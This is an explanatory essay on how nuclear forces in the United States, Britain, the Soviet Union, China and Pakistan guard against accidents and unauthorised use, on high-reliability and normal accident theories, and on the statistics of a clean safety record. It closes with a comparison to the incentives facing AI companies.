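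Lowther returned to the three missile bases a year after the investigation and interviewed more than 50 people, from wing commanders to enlisted airmen. He found the bases very different from the year before. According to his article, the Air Force had carried out or begun 98 percent of the Force Improvement Program's recommendations. But he was assessing reforms his own team had helped shape, and a year is too short to test them. Some experienced missileers told him they feared new leaders would move the money and staff elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War.

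Later GAO audits were more independent, but they tracked a different list of reforms. The Pentagon took 175 recommendations from the Independent Review, a secret internal review and a memorandum by the head of US Strategic Command, and divided them into 247 tasks for particular services and offices. In August 2021, seven years after the reviews, GAO reported that the Pentagon had closed nine more of these tasks since March 2020 and proposed closing another 11.

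A closed task shows that officials completed an action, but not that it worked. GAO examined this problem for the guards who protect nuclear weapons, whose morale and working conditions had also worried the reviewers in 2014. The Pentagon measured progress on many of the recommendations about guards mainly by surveying morale within units. GAO judged the survey results from 2014 to 2019 unreliable because few people had answered, some data were missing and officials had entered other data wrongly. The Air Force had since found better ways to measure progress, but the Pentagon had not considered whether to use them. GAO's judgement applied to guards rather than missile crews, so it does not show that the reforms at Malmstrom failed.

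In January 2021 the Pentagon gave oversight of its nuclear forces to a new group, which had grown out of quarterly briefings to the secretary of defense about replacing old weapons. GAO found that the Pentagon had not defined the group's responsibilities or decided how to monitor long-standing problems in the nuclear forces. The Pentagon agreed that it needed to do both.

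## How did other nuclear states arrange control?

Bombing scores, monthly tests and 90-member inspection teams were American choices, and other states with similar weapons chose differently. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019) objected that theories of nuclear control rest almost entirely on American experience. It pointed out that newer nuclear states often face domestic threats and money shortages that the United States never had to plan for. Britain, the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan all faced the always/never problem with very different armed forces. Comparing them helps show which controls the weapons require and which were only preferences of the American services.

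### Trusting British officers

In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, recommended coded locks for British nuclear weapons. The Royal Navy replied that its officers could be trusted to follow orders, and its missiles never got the locks. This account comes from a BBC *Newsnight* investigation, as reported by WSWS (2007), a socialist news site. According to the same broadcast, the Royal Air Force used a bicycle lock key to arm its nuclear bombs, which had no other security until the last one left service in 1998. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was once the defence ministry's senior official for nuclear policy, dates the end of such weapons to 1994.

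Britain's only nuclear weapons are now Trident missiles on four submarines, one of which is always on patrol. The missiles still have no coded locks. The Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that locks are irrelevant because so many people must act together to fire a missile. Gower attributes their absence to the need for a submarine to be able to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government.

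Gower's reason is stronger. The US Navy faced the same difficulty and still fitted coded controls, but it has more submarines and can send orders from aircraft if its command centres are destroyed. Britain keeps one submarine on patrol, so a single missing code could disable the whole force. Gower's reason doesn't explain why the RAF's bombs had no locks, since they were kept on airfields in Britain and Germany much like the American bombs that had them. Trust in officers probably explains that better.

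Britain applies the two-person rule. The prime minister gives the order in the presence of two officials, one military and one civilian. At each later stage, two people confirm that the message is genuine, without decoding it. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate it again, using code material that matches the sets held by the two officials in London. The captain and the second-in-command then open a safe containing the codes and the firing trigger. To launch without authorisation, a captain would need several accomplices but would not need anything from anyone ashore.

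A minister told Parliament in February 2026 that only Britain's prime minister can authorise the firing of its nuclear weapons (Hansard, *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026). Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of each submarine, with instructions in case the prime minister is dead. The captain may open this letter of last resort only after a long series of checks has convinced him that an attack has devastated Britain. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) lists the options that officials have offered prime ministers: fire, don't fire, place the submarine under allied command, or do what seems most reasonable, which would leave the decision to the captain.

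Robert Forsyth, who served as a second-in-command and a captain in Britain's earlier Polaris submarines, wrote in a reply to Gower's paper that he and the other senior officer on board had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Neither wanted to be the man who started a nuclear war. Gower answered that the agreement was insubordination, that it had left a gap in the defence of Britain and NATO, and that other officers with similar doubts had honourably resigned.

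Forsyth and Gower both appealed to professional honour but reached opposite conclusions. Forsyth thought an honourable officer would not start a nuclear war, while Gower thought such an officer would either obey an elected government or leave. Major Hering lost his career after openly asking his question, even though he said he would obey. Forsyth, by contrast, made a private agreement to disobey in some circumstances, and the Navy also put him in charge of its course for future submarine captains.

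The Navy probably could not have found out whether a crew privately intended to refuse a first strike, because such a crew would do as well as any other in drills. Each patrol receives practice firing messages, and crews follow some of them as far as a simulated launch. These messages have their own encryption so that nobody can mistake one for a real order, a precaution the radar operators at Moorestown lacked in 1962. A separate organisation in the ministry analyses every patrol, and Gower writes that no test message has ever failed to arrive.

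### Soviet bodies that watched one another

Soviet leaders relied less on trust and more on dividing the means of using nuclear weapons between organisations that reported separately. The 12th Main Directorate, a branch of the defence ministry, stored and maintained the warheads. It answered directly to the defence minister, so a commander with missiles or aircraft needed its cooperation to arm them. The KGB, the Soviet security service, placed its own officers in military units to look for disloyalty, and they reported to the KGB instead of the unit's commander. The Communist Party also had political officers in the units. According to some Western studies, KGB troops also held the warheads in the early Cold War, but this is harder to confirm.

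Missiles on constant alert had to carry their warheads, so codes provided much of the control that storing the warheads separately would have given. Until at least the early 1990s, the General Staff and the commanders of the forces had to send two different codes before anyone could launch. Lewis and Tertrais quote Blair's summary that the political leaders had the right to use the weapons, while the generals had the ability.

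The drawback was that an attack on Moscow might kill people whose codes were essential. Soviet leaders were suspicious of their officers, but this risk meant they had to leave some of them the means to retaliate. They did so through Perimetr, a last-resort system that Russia inherited. Someone in authority has to switch it on beforehand. If nuclear weapons then explode on Russian soil and all contact with the leadership is lost, duty officers can send the launch order by firing rockets that broadcast it. Lewis and Tertrais know of no other case in which the Soviet system gave permission to launch in advance.

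### Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo

The divided system had a gap at sea. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The crews were supposed to wait for an order from Moscow but could physically have fired without one. On 27 October American destroyers found the submarine B-59 and, not knowing about its nuclear torpedo, dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow and did not know that the charges were only signals.

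Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intelligence team on board, published his recollections in 2002. In his account, heat and bad air had exhausted the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then talked to the political officer and to Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface instead.

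In Orlov's account, Savitsky mastered his anger after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. The popular version goes further: the captain and the political officer wanted to fire, and Arkhipov alone voted no. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, doubted that Savitsky had given the order at all. The historian Serhii Plokhy places the worst moment later, after B-59 had surfaced. An American aircraft dropped flares, Savitsky took them for an attack and ordered a dive, and Arkhipov noticed that an American ship was signalling an apology. Arkhipov died in 1998, before the story became famous.

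Arkhipov probably had a calming influence, as the accounts agree. He held the same rank as Savitsky and belonged to the brigade's staff, not the submarine's crew, so he was freer to disagree than a junior officer would have been. He was there by chance, since two of the four submarines had no such senior officer on board. The Soviet Navy does not seem to have held the episode against him, and he retired as a vice admiral.

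### Petrov and the false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer showed one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew as an engineer that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as missile exhaust.

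Petrov did not control any missiles, and others would also have had to believe the warning before the Soviet Union retaliated, so the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is too strong. But he gave his superiors a correct judgement when they had only minutes to decide, and he later said that he had been far from certain of it.

Petrov's superiors first praised him and promised a reward. Then investigators asked why he had not filled in the log during the alarm. He answered that he had a telephone in one hand and the intercom in the other. He got a reprimand for the log and no reward, and he left the service early. In 1999 Petrov told the American journalist David Hoffman that honouring him would have meant admitting that the system was faulty, which would have embarrassed the generals and scientists responsible for it.

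Petrov's reprimand resembles the one Sergeant Kennedy received after Damascus. The rule about keeping a log was sensible, because logs help investigators. But another duty officer who heard what happened to Petrov would have learned that it was safer to pass on whatever the computer reported.

### Chinese warheads and the Rocket Force

China long guarded against unauthorised use mainly by keeping warheads away from missiles. Its land-based missiles belong to the Rocket Force, which takes orders from the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party controls the armed forces. Lewis and Tertrais cite one specialist's claim that the leadership sends separate orders to the units holding missiles and those holding warheads. Several launch steps also need two officers, and the procedure stops automatically if any step fails verification. Narang counts China among the states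 that would wait longest to hand over the ability to fire, perhaps until after a nuclear attack.

This arrangement suited a country that planned to retaliate slowly. It doesn't work for submarines on patrol, which must carry their warheads. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged that China might have begun keeping a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. As that number grows, China will have to rely more on codes and its officers.

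China has removed many of those officers. In July 2023 President Xi Jinping replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with men from the navy and air force. The party expelled the new commander, Wang Houbin, in October 2025. In May 2026 a military court convicted two former defence ministers of bribery and gave them death sentences that will become life imprisonment after two years. One, Wei Fenghe, had been the Rocket Force's first commander. The other, Li Shangfu, had spent most of his career in missiles and procurement, according to NPR's *China gives suspended death sentences to 2 ex-defense ministers* (2026). *China gives suspended death sentences to two former defense ministers* (Jiang, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, of 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and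 another 65 officers missing or possibly purged.

In the latest cases, on 21 September 2026, the party and the military expelled General Zhang Youxia, who had been the highest-ranking officer, and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) lists dereliction of duty among the accusations. The state news agency wrote of "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026).

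The removals and the two bribery convictions are established, although outsiders have seen little of the evidence. The more dramatic claims about faulty equipment are not established. NDTV's *Behind China's Military Purge* repeats a 2024 Bloomberg report that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silos whose lids did not open properly. The report didn't specify the type of missile, and China built its large new silo fields for solid-fuel missiles, whose fuel can't be replaced with water. The faulty lids are more plausible, but no public evidence confirms them. NPR also notes that Xi has used the campaign to secure political loyalty, so a general's removal doesn't prove that his unit's equipment was defective.

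If the reports are even partly right, China failed on the "always" side, meaning that some missiles might not have launched when ordered. Storing warheads separately from missiles stops a rogue unit, but it doesn't reveal a silo that won't open. An officer who had paid for his promotion, or taken money from the builder, would have had a strong reason to report that the silo worked. The purge may deter bribery, but it also gives honest officers a reason to hide faults they inherited. It has also changed who makes decisions. The Central Military Commission had seven members when Lewis and Tertrais described it, but by May 2026 it had only Xi and one general, whose job is to enforce party discipline.

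### Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division

In Pakistan, the army runs most of the system. The Strategic Plans Division, a military staff set up around the time of the 1999 coup, manages the weapons, guards them and screens the people who work with them. General Khalid Kidwai led it until 2013, whereas American wing commanders typically moved on after about two years. His long tenure let him see the results of his own decisions, but it also meant that no successor came in to question them.

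Pakistani officials describe a screening programme partly modelled on the American one. Investigators look into a candidate's family, finances, politics and religious views, and they repeat the checks. Pakistan had reason to ask about beliefs, because a retired nuclear engineer, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had met Osama bin Laden in 2001. The best-known Pakistani insider, however, was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the main uranium enrichment laboratory. He sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and confessed on television in 2004. The state had given him unusual freedom because it wanted a bomb quickly. How much senior officers knew about the sales is still disputed. Screening would not have stopped Khan, because he was a national hero and nobody dared to supervise him.

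Civilians are formally in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which has five politicians and four officers and decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority. Lewis and Tertrais argue that the military would decide in practice, because the head of the Strategic Plans Division joins the committee on nuclear use and gives officers a majority. By their own figures, however, adding him produces a five-to-five tie. They are still probably right that the military would decide, since the army has ruled Pakistan for long periods and controls the weapons.

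In peacetime Pakistan reportedly stores its weapons in parts, and a former official has said that three people each hold part of the code that enables a weapon. Narang expects much of this protection to disappear early in a war with India. Pakistan wants its short-range Nasr missiles to deter an Indian invasion, so it would have to assemble them and send them towards the front before India could cut communications. Crews with little experience of handling live nuclear weapons might then have everything they needed to fire them. Careful peacetime custody could add to the danger by denying crews that experience.

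### What the comparison can show

Lewis and Tertrais found that every nuclear state except North Korea, about which little is known, claims to apply a two-person rule at some point. Because these governments differ so much, the rule probably meets a need created by the weapons themselves, though some states copied it from others. The use of coded locks and separate storage varies much more, depending on how quickly a state expects to fire and whom its leaders distrust. None of the other four states is known to rank crews by score as the United States does, but outsiders know too little about daily life in their units to be sure.

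Comparing how well the arrangements worked is much harder, because failures came to light in such different ways.

| Event | When outsiders learned of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| B-59's nuclear torpedo, 1962 | 2002 | A former member of the crew |
| Forsyth's agreement, by 1981 | By 2018 | Forsyth himself |
| Petrov's false alarm, 1983 | 1990s | A retired Soviet general |
| Khan's sales, from the 1980s | 2003–04 | Foreign intelligence and inspectors |
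| Bribery among Chinese generals | From 2023 | The government that removed them |

American accidents reached the public through Congress, auditors, journalists and declassified files, often within months. The Soviet stories came out after the state collapsed and its officers could talk. China has published the cases its leader wanted known. A list of known incidents would therefore make the United States look the most careless of the five, though it may only be the most open. Arkhipov, Petrov and Forsyth are also known because they or their colleagues survived to tell the story and it reflected well on somebody. An officer who came close to firing and was stopped by luck would have much less reason to speak.

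## Are nuclear forces high-reliability organisations?

As far as anyone knows, there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, and a government could hardly have concealed one. Optimists about high-reliability organisations would credit that record to skill, while normal accident theory suggests that luck played a larger part.

### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

The optimistic view comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where in the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin noticed that some organisations with hazardous jobs were doing far better than existing theories predicted. They chose three to study: the federal air traffic control system, Pacific Gas and Electric's power network in California, and flight operations on the Navy's aircraft carriers Enterprise and Carl Vinson. They later added a nuclear power plant, according to Bourrier (2011),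 in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*. None of the cases concerned nuclear weapons.

The carriers were the most extreme case. Jets take off and land on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs, and many of the crew are about twenty years old. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the crew stops a landing aircraft with a cable. Four engines control the cables, and separate teams set each engine by hand for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the tailhook out, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people listen while the teams report the settings, and experienced listeners react at once to any departure from the routine.

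By April 1987 Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million settings. There was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought six or seven such serious errors might have happened across the whole fleet in twenty years.

An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy, but events on the flight deck often move too fast for sailors to consult their superiors. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations if he sees a danger. His superiors may criticise his judgement later, but they don't punish him for being wrong, and they often praise him publicly if he was right. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, describes this as part of a wider pattern in which decisions follow the hierarchy during routine operations but pass to whoever knows most about the problem in an emergency.

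Rochlin and colleagues were surprised that aircraft carriers did so well despite constant turnover. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes every forty months. This causes confusion, and crews sometimes lose what their predecessors learned. But someone is always teaching a newcomer, so people keep re-examining procedures that a settled crew would take for granted. Missile crews had plenty of stability and routine, which the researchers thought could be more dangerous than turnover because they make people complacent.

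The carriers' performance also depended on money and time. When the Navy cut one ship's preparatory training by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, at visibly higher risk. Rochlin and colleagues warned that the Navy was reluctant to say it wasn't ready until conditions were already bad. The missile force behaved similarly when it kept its missiles on alert with too few experienced technicians.

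### Five principles

The organisational theorist Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley project, wanted to know what people in such organisations do from moment to moment. In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) called the answer "collective mindfulness" and divided it into five habits. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned these into advice for managers. The table gives a practice for each habit and a nuclear case from earlier sections in which people did the opposite.

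| Principle | A practice that applies it | A nuclear case of the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure: treat small oddities as warnings | Carrier crews listen for any unusual engine setting | A maintenance chief at Minot noticed a wrong number and didn't report it |
| Reluctance to simplify: don't assume a new problem is a familiar, harmless one | Engineers investigate each debris strike on a spacecraft afresh, as NASA's managers failed to do before losing the shuttle Columbia | Everyone at Minot assumed the missiles were empty |
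| Sensitivity to operations: leaders know how the work is going | Senior officers watch a carrier's combat centre even when it is calm | By 2007 few senior officers worked on nuclear forces every day |
| Commitment to resilience: be able to cope when something breaks | Officers learn several jobs so they can replace one another | A missile unit had 40 percent of the experienced technicians it needed |
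| Deference to expertise: let the person who knows most decide | Any sailor on deck can stop flights | At Damascus, generals in Nebraska made the decisions |

These cases show failures to follow the principles, but in other cases people followed them, such as the crew at Barksdale that checked the missiles and found the warheads. The principles are also incomplete. The blog post *High reliability organizations* notes that Weick and Sutcliffe give little prominence to some things other writers stress, such as a safety executive who has real power and is independent of production. Sandia lacked such an executive in 1974. Its engineers were already preoccupied with failure, but nobody with the authority to modify the bombs wanted to listen.

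Deference to expertise also has a limit that matters a great deal for nuclear weapons. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) discusses it. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing but can't order one. Stopping is nearly always safe at sea because there is little other traffic, so the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. But a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway.

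Nuclear forces can safely let anyone stop a bomb from being moved or loaded in peacetime. They can't treat a refusal to launch the same way, because a government that relies on the threat of retaliation also regards a failure to launch as a disaster. The carrier rule would have helped at Minot, but it wouldn't have settled the argument between Major Hering and the Air Force.

### Rickover's reactors

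The strongest case for the optimists may be the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which the Berkeley group did not study. Soule points out in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* that the researchers watched carriers' flight decks but not the reactors that powered the ships. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme from the late 1940s until 1982 and was accountable for the reactors' design, crew training and safety. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, which made it hard for either to overrule him.

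Rickover personally interviewed the officers who applied to serve on nuclear ships. When Jimmy Carter, the future president, admitted in his interview that he hadn't always done his best at the Naval Academy, Rickover asked why not. Captains of nuclear ships wrote to Rickover directly about their problems. Unlike most Air Force wing commanders, he was still in charge when the faults in his early decisions came to light, because he stayed for three decades. In 1982 President Reagan set an eight-year term for Rickover's successors, which is still unusually long for a military post.

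Rickover also had a strong incentive to avoid accidents. One bad reactor accident in a foreign harbour could have closed ports around the world to American nuclear ships.

The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident in several thousand reactor-years of operation. The Soviet navy used reactors for the same purpose and had several fatal accidents with them. On the submarine K-19 in 1961, a cooling failure exposed the crew to radiation that killed eight men within weeks. The contrast suggests that the American programme's success was not just luck. But it can't show how much of the difference came from Rickover's training and discipline, because the Soviet reactors also differed in design and construction.

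Rickover's record concerns reactors, not weapons. A reactor runs every day, so its crew can see faults and learn from them, while a warhead sits idle for years. A crew that is unsure can usually shut the reactor down, though this can be dangerous at sea. When the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, its reactor had probably shut down as designed, leaving too little power to reach the surface. The exact cause is still uncertain, but the Navy afterwards made it possible to restart reactors faster.

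Nobody had the combined responsibility for nuclear weapons that Rickover had for naval reactors. Laboratories designed the weapons, the armed services kept them, and a Pentagon committee chairman wrote the safety standards. Giving one person all these jobs would have made it harder to pass the blame, but it would also have removed some of the outsiders who caught mistakes. Personal selection and long tenure don't guarantee safety. LeMay ran Strategic Air Command for almost nine years with equally high standards, but he used his power mainly to make bombers ready for war. Rickover's system also didn't prevent the later cheating at Charleston.

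### Why Perrow expected accidents

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where a small fault grew into a partial meltdown while the operators misunderstood what was happening. He argued that systems are prone to such accidents when they are interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both terms. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others, so there is little time to correct a mistake.

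Perrow argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, some combination of small faults will eventually spread faster than anyone can understand it. He called this a normal accident because it follows from the system's design, even if it happens rarely. Loose coupling gives people time to work out what is wrong when a complex system surprises them, and engineers can foresee how a simple, tightly coupled system will fail, though it may fail quickly.

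Perrow thought that extra safety devices often make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966 a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should not build some systems at all if an accident in them would be catastrophic. He classed nuclear weapons and early-warning systems as complex and tightly coupled.

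Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in his 1993 book on nuclear weapons, *The Limits of Safety*. Nuclear forces looked like a good case for high-reliability theory, because they had money, discipline, many backup systems and no accidental nuclear detonation. The near misses Sagan studied persuaded him that Perrow was closer to the truth. He added to Perrow's argument that self-interest keeps organisations from learning. The discipline that the Berkeley researchers admired can make this worse if it teaches people to protect their unit from outsiders. Sagan also predicted that new nuclear states would run even greater risks than the United States.

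### Two theories that can explain anything

Bourrier credits Sagan with starting the debate by being the first to present the two schools as rivals. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group was following up Perrow's work, not competing with it. Perrow disagreed, and suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the people they studied. Rochlin had already regretted the label "high-reliability organisation", because it suggested that the group had measured these organisations against a fixed standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" would have been better. That claim is easier to defend but much less reassuring, since an organisation can seek reliability without achieving it.

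The two schools also used different evidence. Perrow and Sagan mostly read documents written after something had gone wrong, so they naturally found failures. The Berkeley researchers watched people at work on ordinary days, and anyone who visits a well-regarded ship in peacetime will mostly see things go well. Roberts concedes that most research on high reliability still begins by picking organisations that seem to be succeeding. If ten safe companies all hold a safety briefing every morning, the briefing may not be what makes them safe, because ten companies with terrible records may hold one too. Researchers would have to visit those companies to find out.

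Leveson and colleagues complain that either side can claim almost any event, including Sagan's near misses. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, that would help explain why his classification seemed to fit the accidents.

The optimists have a similar problem, because no accident can count against their theory if an organisation can lose its high-reliability status on the day of the accident. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it, killing nine people. The anaesthesia safety newsletter APSF (2003) noted that two of the submarine's technicians had failed to question their captain, though their jobs required it, and concluded that the crew had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

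A fairer test defines a high-reliability organisation without reference to its accidents. Rochlin did this in 1993 with six criteria, which Roberts reprints. Nuclear forces clearly meet some of them. For example, they cannot rely on trial and error because they may not survive the first error. They do badly on two other criteria.

A high-reliability organisation can't easily trade safety for capacity, and outsiders notice and criticise any decline in its service or safety almost immediately. The armed services repeatedly traded safety for capacity, for instance when the Navy chose a more dangerous explosive to carry more warheads farther. Airline passengers notice the same day if air traffic control stops working properly, but nobody outside Minot noticed for years that crews were skipping checks, because a neglected nuclear weapon looks the same as a well-kept one and nobody ever uses it.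 By these criteria, nuclear forces as a whole are not high-reliability organisations, even if most of their people are careful, because they lack the constant outside pressure that keeps air traffic controllers alert.

### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson and colleagues think both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part or a person is reliable if they do what their instructions specify under the expected conditions. A system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product without interruption while poisoning everyone nearby, and a plant that is never built is safe even though it produces nothing.

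NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 even though every part apparently worked as intended. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a false signal, as engineers had expected. Following its instructions, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. A spare set of legs would not have helped, because the mistake was in how the legs and the software worked together.

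Weapons engineers generally use "reliability" to mean the probability that a weapon works when someone with authority uses it. That is the "always" side of the always/never problem, so a nuclear force can be extremely reliable and still dangerous. Strategic Air Command trained its crews to a very high standard, but they flew with bombs that might not have been safe in a crash. Mistaken use is the clearest example, because a perfectly reliable force would carry out an attack that a president ordered in response to a false warning.

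Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the Berkeley cases disprove Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere. These systems are loosely coupled, so Perrow would have expected them to be fairly safe. But Leveson and colleagues go too far in claiming that safety did not conflict with other goals on a peacetime carrier. Rochlin and colleagues saw such conflicts. For example, fewer aircraft would have made the deck safer, but the Navy wanted as many on board as possible.

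The criticism of Perrow is more useful for nuclear forces. He classified whole industries, although engineers can design tightly or loosely coupled systems within the same industry. Bombers that turn back unless they get a further order leave time to discover that a warning was false. Missiles on alert leave only a few minutes, and warheads stored separately from their missiles leave much longer. A government can therefore make serious accidents less likely by changing how it keeps its weapons, even if the organisation that runs them does not improve, but such changes usually slow its response.

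### What a clean record can prove

Leveson and colleagues also cite the absence of accidental detonations as evidence against Perrow, who had put nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category. Simple statistics show why this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

Suppose a country has kept 20,000 nuclear weapons for 45 years without an accidental detonation. These round figures are only illustrative, and they give 900,000 weapon-years. If every weapon has the same small chance *p* of detonating by accident each year, and the weapons are independent, the probability of a clean record is

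(1 − *p*)^900,000 ≈ e^(−900,000*p*)

The largest risk still reasonably consistent with the record is the one that makes this probability 5 percent. Then 900,000*p* is about 3, so *p* is about 3.3 in a million. Statisticians call this a 95 percent upper bound, because a larger risk would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20. At that rate, a force of 4,000 weapons would have about a 1.3 percent chance of an accidental detonation each year (4,000 × 3.3 in a million), or about 33 percent over thirty years.

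The upper bound is the level of risk above which the record starts to look implausible, and the real risk could be thousands of times smaller. Experience alone can't show that weapons meet standards as strict as those Carl Walske set in 1968. To show with the same confidence that a weapon has less than a one in a billion chance of detonating over its lifetime, a country would need about three billion weapon lifetimes without a detonation.

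The assumptions that all weapons face the same risk and that their risks are independent are also doubtful. A bomb on a B-52 in 1961 was in far more danger than a modern warhead in a bunker. Governments have retired many of the worst designs and stopped flying bombers with live weapons, so the risk per weapon is probably lower today than the historical average, though a future crisis could bring back some of the old practices. Weapons of the same type aren't independent because they can share a fault. If that fault matters only in a fire, thousands of weapon-years in storage without a fire provide almost no evidence about it.

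Accidents are a more direct test, but there have been far fewer of them. None of the 25 Air Force aircraft accidents between 1950 and 1968 caused a nuclear explosion. If all 25 had been equally good tests, the same method would rule out only a risk above about 11 percent per accident. The accidents rule out even less than that, because some early bombs did not have their nuclear cores inside and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

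The next table ignores individual weapons and asks how likely 45 clean years would be for different levels of risk across a whole force.

| Yearly chance of an accidental detonation | Chance of 45 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 10% |

The record is fairly good evidence against a yearly risk of 5 percent. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between estimates of 0.01 percent and 1 percent, even though these differ by a factor of 100. Someone who initially thought those two estimates equally likely should, after 45 clean years, give the lower one a 61 percent chance of being right and the higher one 39 percent.

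These calculations don't cover unauthorised or mistaken use. Those risks depend on people and crises, and a peacetime year without incidents is weak evidence of what would happen during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis.

Researchers could learn much more from events that happen often. Suppose that crews at a careful base skip a required check in 1 percent of weapon movements and crews at a careless base skip it in 10 percent (these figures are invented). An observer who watches 50 movements is more than a hundred times more likely to see no skipped checks at the careful base than at the careless one. The comparison works only if the crews behave as they would with nobody watching.

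## How do incentives in AI companies compare?

A company that builds advanced AI faces much the same temptation as the base commander who could improve his readiness figures by dropping a maintenance check. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, can measure what a new model can do, when it comes out and how much customers pay for it. They can't count the cyberattacks that a safeguard prevented or the accidents that an extra month of testing averted. A manager who releases a model on time has something to show for it, but if she rightly holds it back, nobody can tell whether she prevented any harm.

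The pattern is common in other industries. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that incentives tend to shift effort towards making a product do more and away from safety work, which people see as adding cost and delay. Under business pressure, Boeing cut back many safety activities for a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner. It told regulators that the subsystem had already worked well on a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

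Schedules can also weaken safety standards. *Reflections on safety*, by a former spacecraft test engineer, compares AI development with the space shuttle programme. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of Challenger, found that NASA had subtly altered its safety criteria so it could still certify flights in time. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

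The likeness is weaker on most other points.

| Point of comparison | Nuclear forces | AI companies | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What superiors can see | Readiness, but not accidents averted | Capability and release dates, but not harm averted | Strong |
| Who sets the goal | Political leaders | Founders, boards and investors | Weak |
| Who pays for delay | The service loses readiness | The company may lose revenue and staff to rivals | Weak |
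| What counts as catastrophe | A short, agreed list | No settled list | Absent |
| How soon failure shows | Rarely, except in near misses | Often within days, but some faults stay hidden | Weak |
| Secrecy | Insiders control most of the evidence | Insiders control most of the evidence | Strong |
| Pay and promotion | Rank, often based on scores | Largely shares in the company | Weak |
| Leaving | Officers serve fixed terms | Staff can resign and join a rival | Weak |

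### Who sets the goal and who pays for delay

AI companies largely choose their own missions, whereas Strategic Air Command could argue with a president about how ready its bombers should be but didn't choose its mission. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with employees, the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

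The founders' goals also conflict. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. But Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

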